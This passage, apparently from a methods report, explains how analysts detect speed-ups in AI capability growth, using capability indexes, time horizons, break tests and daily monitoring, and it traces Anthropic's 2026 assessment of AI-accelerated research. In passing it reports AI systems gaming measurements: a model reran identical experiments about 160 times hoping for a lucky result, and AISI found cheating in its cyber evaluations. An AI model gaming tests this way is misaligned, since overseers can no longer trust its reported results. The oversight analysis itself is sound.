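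The formula depends only on differences, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old and easy test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. The public index uses different units, in which GPT-5 scores about 150.

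Ho and colleagues calculated each model's error bar by moving that model's capability away from its best-fit value until the fit became 5% worse. A wide bar means that the scores don't constrain the model's capability much. But the 5% is a convention and doesn't correspond to a stated probability, so an analyst can't treat the bar as a 95% interval or use it as a standard error when setting an alert threshold. Repeating the whole fit on random resamples of the tests would give a better estimate of the uncertainty for setting a threshold.

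Most models score near zero on a new test at first, and Ho and colleagues think that their method therefore overestimates the test's difficulty. If a new model then does well on the test, the method may overestimate that model's capability until more results arrive. New scores can also change the values of older models, because the method estimates everything jointly. As with late reports, an analyst should keep dated copies of the index. Otherwise, a later trial of a detector will use numbers that nobody had at the time.

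A single number can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A surge confined to one field could therefore be hard to see in the index, but analysts can look for it by comparing predicted and actual scores on individual tests.

### Time horizons

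An index value such as 2.65 means little by itself. METR, a non-profit research group, instead measures capability by how long tasks take people. Its test has 228 software tasks, and METR usually timed about four engineers on each. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid times, it used an expert's estimate.

METR originally estimated a model's time horizon, at a 50% chance of success, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures:

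log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. Suppose a hypothetical model has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. The chance is 50% when log₂(t) is 7, so the time horizon is 128 minutes. At 80% reliability it is only 26 minutes.

Ho and colleagues found that their index predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale. Their formula for converting an index score C to a time horizon, exp(3.69C − 4.58), gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's data give about 4 minutes.

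Estimates of a model's horizon become very uncertain once it can do nearly all the longest tasks. The table shows this for a hypothetical test whose ten longest tasks each take 16 hours. The analyst estimates the horizon from these ten tasks alone, with b fixed at 0.6.

| Tasks solved | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 43 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 79 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 203 hours |
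| 10 of 10 | No finite estimate |

One extra success can multiply the estimate by 2.6, which would look like a surge to anyone who ignored the uncertainty. Longer tasks are the only real remedy, but timing people on them is slow and expensive because each task takes days or weeks.

AISI has reached this limit with its own time horizons for cybersecurity. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of its longest tasks, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security reports that without the cap, success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate reliable horizons. The cap keeps scores below the ceiling, but the result then depends on how many tokens it allows. AISI found that raising such caps changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

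METR added the last point on its public chart, for Claude Mythos, in the same month. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data behind the chart, which cover 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with every doubling of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate this relationship from the data. They also account for similarities between tasks from the same family, and for the tendency of repeated runs of one model on one task to give the same result. Their method predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than the baseline they chose, a variant of METR's method.

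Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

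Today's best models are well past 30 minutes, where doublings are again more comparable. But an analyst who estimates normal growth from the period when models were crossing the flat stretch will set the baseline too high and may miss a real acceleration.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

A more basic objection to every scale of AI capability is that test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. In item response theory, the distances between models come from the assumed S-shaped curve. Another curve might fit the scores about as well while stretching one part of the scale and compressing another. Epoch's index has risen roughly in a straight line while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially, yet both rank models in nearly the same order. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, every doubling of the horizon would add as much capability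 as all earlier progress combined.

Test designers aim for tasks that current models can almost do, so new tests get harder as models improve. A steady rise in a capability index could partly reflect how regularly designers produce these harder tests.

Defenders of these scales argue that changing the curve would alter the gaps between particular models but probably not the broad trend. This defence is weak because Epoch's scores also have a correlation of about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, which contains no information about distances. METR's approach is stronger because the time a task takes humans has a meaning outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian found that this time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, despite the flat stretch. But a four-hour task does not necessarily require twice as much capability as a two-hour one.

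The best reply for detecting surges is that if growth suddenly doubles, it doubles at that moment on every smooth scale. But analysts have to compare months of data from before and after the change. Suppose capability rises by 1 unit a year until it reaches 2, then by 2 units a year. The table compares growth in the year before the change with growth in the year after it, on this scale and on an exponential one, where the score is e to the power of capability.

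| | Gain in the year before | Gain in the year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale, growth doubles | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential scale, growth doubles | 4.7 | 47 | 10 |
| Exponential scale, no change | 4.7 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

The apparent acceleration in the last row is caused entirely by the scale. Before looking for a surge, an analyst should therefore choose a scale on which past growth was nearly straight. Checking the result on a second scale is also sensible. A developer that has promised to strengthen safeguards once a model can perform a particular attack can avoid the problem of choosing a scale, because it only needs to know whether the model can perform that attack.

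### Testing a deployed model every day

All these measures depend on new models, but an operator or a customer can also run the same tasks every day on a model already in use. Its performance may change after release if the developer updates it under the same name or changes the effort setting or the software around it. The methods for usage counts also apply to the series of daily test results.

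Suppose an operator runs 50 tasks a day, each with a 50% chance of success. The daily pass rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 55% is too small to detect from a single day's results. Each day after the rise provides about 0.25 nats of evidence for it. At one false alarm a year, the rule of thumb for detection delay gives 24 days, but a CUSUM whose threshold is set for exactly that rate detects the rise in about 14 days on average.

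| Tasks a day | Daily standard error | Average delay, 5-point rise | Average delay, 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 14 days | 5 days |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 9 days | 3 days |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 5 days | 2 days |

Detecting falls as well as rises requires a second CUSUM, and both thresholds must be slightly higher to keep the total rate of false alarms the same. The calculation also assumes that results vary independently, but a fault at the provider can affect a whole day's tasks at once. The operator should therefore check the standard error against the variation between ordinary days.

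Improvements are easiest to detect on tasks that the model passes about half the time. In the logistic formula, an improvement that raises the pass rate on such a task from 50% to 55% would raise a 90% pass rate only to 92% and a 10% pass rate only to 12%. If half of the 50 tasks had a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%, detecting this improvement would take about 29 days instead of 14. Drawing a new random mixture of easy and hard tasks each day would lengthen the delay to about 55 days, because the proportion of easy tasks would vary from day to day.

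A fixed set of tasks is therefore better statistically, but the tasks may leak into training data through the test requests. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize keeps a further 55 games for its competition and doesn't use them to test models through outside companies' APIs. An operator could likewise hold back some tasks and use them only after an alert. A rise in scores on the daily tasks but not on the reserved ones would suggest a leak. Staff should also check the records of newly passed tasks for cheating, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

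When the model passes most of the daily tasks, the operator has to add harder ones before the set becomes too easy to show further improvement. Running the old and new tasks side by side for a few weeks puts both on one scale. Without this overlap, the pass rate would drop suddenly at the switch even if the model had not changed.

Cost and time limit which tasks an operator can repeat. Running Zero Energy fifty times a day would cost $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, and a typical run takes 15 hours. Short, cheap tasks are more practical for daily monitoring, and operators can reserve the expensive tests for new models and for checking alerts. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that reduces the cost of such checks by continuing to test where results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise.

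## Testing whether capability growth has sped up

An analyst can distinguish faster growth from a single unusually good model by comparing the growth rates before and after some date and checking whether they differ by more than chance would produce.

### Fitting two lines

The simplest version fits one line with a bend in it:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T),

where t is a model's release date and T is the date of the break. The score grows by b points a year before the break and by b + c afterwards. The slope ratio is the second rate divided by the first, so b = 15 and c = 15 give a ratio of 2. A more flexible version fits two unconnected lines, which allows the score to jump at the break as well.

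Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because both could simply copy the single line. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, compares the improvement with what the extra parameters would achieve by chance:

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)].

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, and n is the number of models. If the trend hasn't changed, F averages a little over 1 and, with 17 models, exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time.

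That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the break date before looking at the data. Most analysts try every possible date and keep the one with the largest F. If they tried twelve dates and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false break would be 46% rather than 5%. The results are correlated, as with overlapping daily tests, so the true chance is lower but still well above 5%.

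One safeguard is to run the same search on dates when nothing relevant happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of AI innovation and the public's response to it, did this for each month of 2022. Four months contained well-known events, including the launch of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. The best-fitting break fell in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th out of 12. Someone who picked the best-fitting date and then looked for a cause would probably have found one for February too.

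### TasteVal's break test

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used simulation to correct for the search. Their benchmark tests how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. On each of eight tasks, they compared 20 models with the best of at least two human experts. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same score in half the expert's computing time.

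They fitted the logarithm of the multiplier for the 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out, and tried a break at every release date with at least three models on each side. The largest F, 26.5, came on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. They then tested its significance as follows:

1. Fit a single line to the real data and keep the residuals.
2. Create 3,000 artificial series without a break by adding randomly drawn residuals to the line.
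3. Run the whole search on each series and record its largest F.
4. Count how often these values reach the real one.

Fewer than one series in a thousand had an F as large as 26.5. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The date of the break is less certain than the change in doubling time. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis on 1,000 resamples of the tasks and runs, the search placed the break at 11 December in only 48% of them, and at the release of GPT-5.4 the following March in another 20%.

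The same models showed no significant break on a second measure, the final score regardless of computing time. The largest F on this measure was 7.2, at the same date. An F that large would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time if the date had been fixed in advance, but Jaffe and Sherburn put the probability at 12% after allowing for the search over dates.

The two measures probably disagree because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. The best model, Opus 5.5, finished only 14% above the expert's score but matched it in less than half the time. A small gain in final score can therefore mean a large gain in speed.

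The simulation also draws each residual independently. If the scores of consecutive models are correlated, perhaps because the models share a training method, the simulation understates the chance of a false break.

### Smooth acceleration

*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that when growth speeds up smoothly, a break test with enough data will still report a break. A significant break therefore does not prove that anything happened on the break date.

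Suppose a capability index starts out growing at 5 points a year, and this rate rises steadily by 5 points every year. After four years, the best pair of separate lines splits the data at year two, with slopes of 10 and 20 points a year. An analyst would report that the growth rate had doubled at year two, even though it had risen steadily throughout. After six years, the best split has moved to year three. A real break should stay in roughly the same place as new models arrive, so refitting after each release is a useful way to check for one.

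The alternative is to test for curvature directly by adding a term such as t² or t log t to the straight line and checking whether its coefficient is positive. Vera-Valdés did this for global temperatures since 1970. Because warm months tend to follow warm months, the 5% threshold for the test statistic rose from the usual 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6. Acceleration was still significant in all five of the main temperature datasets.

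To find when acceleration first became detectable, Vera-Valdés repeated the test on 432 periods, each a month longer than the last, and raised the threshold to account for the repeated testing. With t log t, only three of the five datasets then showed significant acceleration, first detectable between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Anyone who retests a capability index after every new model has to make a similar adjustment.

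### An experiment with simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method for combining benchmarks would detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose at a constant rate, with some random scatter, until a known date and then rose faster. One example had 600 models over ten years, and each simulation had 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a constant rate throughout. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped scores too close to 0% or 100%.

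The method had to estimate the models' capabilities from these scores alone. The team then fitted a line with one break to the frontier models' estimated capabilities, without giving the program the date of the break. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded 2.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of growth within two to three months when all models accelerated. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took nearly as long to detect. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

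However, the method often raised false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one monitored period in ten contained a real doubling and the method detected all of them, only about 23% of its alerts would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

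The twofold rule is part of the problem. It ignores how uncertain the two slopes are, so a steep line fitted to a few recent models counts as much as one fitted to twenty. The threshold also equals the acceleration it is supposed to detect, so even a precise estimate of a real doubling falls just below 2 about half the time.

### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues then applied the method to real models, and the result fell just short of their threshold. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the best break date, April 2024, and by 0.689 units a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

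This result would be weak evidence by itself because the false-alarm rate is so high, but other data point the same way. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR had suggested a 2024 speed-up in its original study, based on only six data points, and treats METR's January 2026 update as confirmation.

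The speed-up in METR's series is probably not caused by the uneven difficulty of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability separately from its time horizon. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the horizons from METR's simpler method, so a speed-up in the horizons is likely to reflect a speed-up in ability.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, in September 2024. These models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out five months after the break in the index, which counts against the popular explanation that reasoning models caused it.

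### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares how well eight curves predict the capabilities of AI models not used to fit them, rather than relying on a single break test. The curves are a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, and five smoothly accelerating curves. These five range from one that rises only gradually above a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date.

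For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the early data and predicted the later results, then repeated this with one more observation each time. It judged the curves mainly on their prediction errors over the following six months. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, and removed individual observations or blocks of them to see whether the ranking changed.

| Measure | Sign of acceleration | Curve that predicted well |
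|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Strong | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Strong | Separate lines |
| Index of several mathematics tests | Strong | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 | None | Single straight line |

The separate lines predicted the first three measures combined best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the smooth curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

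WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. The data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

The three positive results are not independent. They mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models on the outcome. The capabilities index also includes some of the mathematics tests. The evidence for acceleration is therefore strong in these fields but weak elsewhere.

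Epoch AI later estimated, using data from 1 September 2026, that the best reasoning models improved by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. When reasoning models first appeared, on 12 September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above that of non-reasoning models, which is about nine months of growth at the slower rate.

This jump may explain why the break seemed to come in April. A continuous line can bend but not jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the reasoning models' higher level. Epoch AI's two trend lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, so a continuous fit could put the bend several months before the first reasoning model even if nothing else had changed.

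### The plateau hypothesis

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani used METR's time horizons to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, to the 15 models that METR had labelled the best of their time, up to November 2025. On their curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025, so the slowdown had already begun.

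The sigmoid fitted these data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes, which gives most weight to the newest models with the longest horizons. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight at any length. The sigmoid also has one more parameter than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not fair and said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

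Later results rule out this simple curve. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling when it is growing fastest. METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for a model from April 2025 and 138 minutes for one from August, so if growth was fastest between them, the ceiling would be a little under four hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the best horizon was around 12 to 16 hours by the time METR stopped updating its chart in May.

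*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. The forecaster had raised the figure to allow for a possible speed-up but soon found it too low.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second version, which is harder to test. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. Basic ability grows fastest in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. This version stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's chart ended two months before the two forecasts diverge, so its time horizons can't show which forecast is more accurate.

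Other measures show little sign of a plateau since then. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the compute multiplier rose from 1.29 for Opus 5, released in July 2026, to 2.30 for Opus 5.5, although both figures are very uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and on AISI's hardest cyber range also came after July. But Ge and colleagues' model allows for a new breakthrough to restart growth, so continued progress does not refute it unless they specify what counts as a breakthrough.

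Epoch AI's comparison was not a good test of the plateau hypothesis either. None of its smooth curves could bend downwards, so a slowdown could have appeared only as a break or as a lower slope for reasoning models.

### How many releases it takes

A hypothetical example shows how soon a test could confirm an acceleration. Suppose a capability index's growth rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. A new best model appears every two months, and scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly.

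The extra growth is 15 points a year, or 2.5 points every two months. The first model after the change is on average 2.5 points above the old trend, or 1.25 standard errors, and the second is 5 points above it. The best combination of the two gives more weight to the second model, where the difference is larger, and the combined evidence is √(2.5² + 5²)/2, or 2.8 standard errors.

With a one-sided 5% test, the chance of detecting the acceleration is 35% after one release and 87% after two. In practice the analyst also has to estimate the old trend, and the third column of the next table assumes twelve earlier releases for this. The last column shows the evidence for faster growth rather than a single jump in capability.

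| Releases after the change | Old trend known | Old trend estimated | Faster growth rather than a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2 months) | 1.25 | 1.1 | None |
| 2 (4 months) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 (6 months) | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 (8 months) | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Two releases can show that scores have risen above the old trend, but not whether growth has sped up or scores have made a single jump. In the example, the scores are 2.5 and 5 points above the old trend. A single jump of 3.75 points would miss each of them by only 1.25 points, well within the scatter of 2. If growth has sped up, later scores will keep moving further above the old trend. It takes about eight months to distinguish faster growth from a jump as clearly as the change itself can be detected after four months.

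The distinction matters for planning because a jump of 3.75 points will leave the index 3.75 points above the old trend a year later, whereas a doubling of growth will put it 15 points above, with the gap still widening.

This ambiguity occurred in Epoch AI's data. The first three record-setting reasoning models, released between September 2024 and March 2025, were 4.0, 8.4 and 8.5 points above the non-reasoning trend. With a scatter of 2 points, a single jump of 7 points could explain all three. It cannot explain GPT-5.5 Pro, which was almost 19 points above the same trend in April 2026. These scores are Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026, so an analyst working when the models were released would have had less precise ones.

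The example is fairly realistic in other respects. Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models came out seven to eight weeks apart on average, and their scores varied around the trend by about 1.2 points. Less variation would shorten the wait before detecting a speed-up, but searching for the break date or repeating the test after each release would lengthen it, because both require a higher threshold.

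Ho and colleagues' simulated detector was faster partly because it had data on far more models, about five a month in their example. It also allowed many more false alarms.

### Release dates and record-setting models

Analysts date a model by its release, but developers can finish it long before then. Suppose the underlying capability grows steadily by 15 points a year and a developer holds a model back for four months. On its release date, the model is 5 points below the trend. If the next model comes out on time two months later, the best score rises by 7.5 points instead of the usual 2.5, which looks like an acceleration.

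More frequent releases can have a similar effect when analysts use the best score available on each day, as some do. If a new best model appears every six months, the best available model is on average three months old, and the average best score is 3.75 points behind the trend. If releases then come every two months, the gap shrinks to 1.25 points, which raises the average best score by 2.5 points relative to the trend without any change in underlying growth. For one version of its comparison, Epoch AI avoided this by drawing straight lines between consecutive records instead of holding the score constant until the next one.

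Most analyses of the frontier use only models that set a record when they came out. This excludes small and cheap models, whose scores are weak evidence about the frontier, but it favours models with lucky test results. If the scores of three equally capable models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score is on average 1.7 points above their true level. With ten such models, it is 3.1 points above. An increase in the number of competing developers can therefore raise the record even if models are no more capable.

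A lucky or exceptional model at the start of a series lowers the estimate of the old growth rate, which makes any later speed-up look larger. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on Epoch AI's index, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus did so by 0.3 points nearly a year later. A straight line fitted to all ten record-setting non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, the line rises by 10.7 points a year, and the ratio of the reasoning models' slope to the non-reasoning models' slope falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

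GPT-4 was a real advance, so there is no good reason to drop it from the data. But a result that depends this much on one model is a weak basis for an exact ratio. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration of about 1.7 with older models included. That estimate helps because GPT-4 is no longer the first point in the series, but their data for the earlier years are thin.

Fitting a trend only to record-setting models also hides slowdowns, because when no model beats the current record, there is no new point to add and the fitted line continues upwards. In Epoch AI's September data, the latest record was Claude Fable 5's, from 9 June 2026. No model listed up to 13 August had beaten that score, but the trend line had risen by another 2.5 points. A gap of two months is normal, but a longer one should count as evidence of slower growth.

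### Changes in the mix of tests

Changing some of the tests can change the estimated growth rate even if the models stay the same. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, corrected or removed flawed ones, and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. It then retested 14 models. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones, so the estimated growth rate was 26% higher.

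The revision made the trend steeper by lowering estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR also changed the list of models slightly and moved to new testing software, but it attributes most of the changes in individual estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

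If METR had used the old tasks for earlier models and the new ones only from GPT-5 onwards, the switch would have looked like a surge. A 55% increase equals about three and a half months of progress at the old rate. Retesting earlier models on the new tasks prevents this, but METR could not retest them all because developers had withdrawn some.

Combining more benchmarks reduces the effect of benchmark choice on the estimated growth rate but does not remove it. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the benchmarks, but 95% of the results ranged from 0.43 to 0.64. An analyst comparing growth before and after a possible break should therefore use the same benchmarks for both periods and repeat the comparison with different ones left out.

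Developers' choice of which tests to train for could also distort the comparison. Ho and colleagues checked for this by making two estimates of capabilities, one from benchmarks that leading developers report and one from benchmarks they don't. Scores were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

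## Anthropic's capability index in 2026, from first signal to confirmation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic reported that the measured capability of its models had risen faster than the earlier trend. On 5 November METR, which had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, concluded that growth had roughly doubled. For much of the time between those dates, Anthropic and outside researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up AI itself had caused. The cause matters because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies only to acceleration due to AI.

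### The threshold and the index

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview gives the policy's threshold for automated AI research as it stood in April 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by fitting roughly two years of progress into one.

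More staff, better tools or more computing power can also speed up progress, but none of them counts towards the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI before the acceleration becomes extreme.

Anthropic uses overall capability growth as a screening test. It reasons that if growth hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up, and if growth has sped up, the company looks for the cause. But if research is getting harder, help from AI may be all that keeps growth at its old rate, and the test would miss that contribution.

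To measure capability growth, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly internal. Only a few tests and models link the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. The two indexes may also measure somewhat different abilities. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale.

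Anthropic calculates the slope ratio as follows:

1. Take each model's score at its best setting for effort and reasoning.
2. Leave out any model that did not beat all of the company's earlier ones.
3. Place the break at one of the three models before the newest.
4. Fit a line with a bend at the break, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

### The first signal

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Six weeks later, the system card reported slope ratios for the capability index between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint chosen.

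A single unusually high score can produce nearly all of that range. When Anthropic assessed its next model, Opus 4.7, it estimated that the old trend was about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. The table shows how the same 5.8 points change the ratio, assuming the model at the break was exactly on the old trend.

| Time from the break to Mythos Preview | Gain the old trend predicts | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
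|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.8 points | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 2.7 |
| 7 weeks | 1.8 points | 7.6 points | 4.2 |

The highest ratio is therefore the weakest evidence. If the break is only two months back, a score 2.3 points too high is enough to double the slope. If scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, an error that large happens by chance in about one in eight releases. If the break is six months back, doubling the slope takes an error of 6.8 points, which would be very rare.

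Most of the tests in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score was uncertain. Anthropic estimated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests. This method is better than Epoch AI's arbitrary 5% rule, but it probably makes the bars too narrow. Any two of the subsets share most of their tests, so their results differ less than results from fresh sets of tests would. For a simple average, the method makes the error bars about half as wide as they should be.

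Anthropic also checked the ratio in two ways. It first removed groups of related tests and groups of models to see how much the ratio changed. It then recalculated the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. The card reports the results without figures, and its descriptions are not entirely consistent. It describes the ratio as relatively stable under the first check, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Anthropic considered the choice of tests the greatest source of uncertainty.

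### Why Anthropic found the threshold uncrossed

The company accepted that its trend had bent upwards but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

First, Anthropic could trace the gains to human research. The people involved said in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

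It also argued that the index is a lagging measure. Any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the score couldn't show what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. This is true, but it is a drawback in a warning system, because a model could cross the threshold and be used inside the company for months before the effect appeared in its successors' scores.

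Another argument used productivity estimates from technical staff, who said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of a wide range of answers). Because research also needs computing power to test ideas, Anthropic estimated that this gain less than doubled the overall rate of progress. Doubling the rate would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If the rate rises as a fixed power of productivity and a 40-fold gain doubles it, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

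Even the fourfold figure is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI helps staff as much as being able to do four hours of work in every hour without it, including meetings and thinking. It considers this very unlikely.

Finally, early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview had proved overstated on inspection. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only the positive claims, which biases the comparison.

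The decision rested mainly on everyday experience with the model rather than on any of these. After talking with staff and watching them work, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example from the card, the model finished a performance task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

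Anthropic relied on judgment because its formal tests were no longer informative. It used to give each model a set of research tasks, and failure showed that the model lacked skills it would need to speed up research. Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on all of them. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any previous model, and promised to keep watching the trend.

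### Readings from May to October

Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the old trend, which was within the error bars. That favoured the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump, but it did not change the slope ratio, because the calculation uses only models that set a record.

In May an outside review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report, which predated Mythos Preview, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's staff survey was small, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

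Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer produced eight times as much code a day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to the figure. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the assumption about quality is a large one. Even if output did double, progress would speed up by only about 14% if it scales with output to the power of 0.19, as Anthropic's estimate implies.

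In August Anthropic published a new risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident of this than before, again because models were reaching the top of its tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also updates the threshold for automated research, so later arguments about the threshold may not be about April's wording.

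By autumn, the company's own estimates of the speed-up were approaching twofold. The system card for Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5-fold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7-fold. The difference between these figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either, so they don't show that the speed-up was growing.

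### METR's assessment

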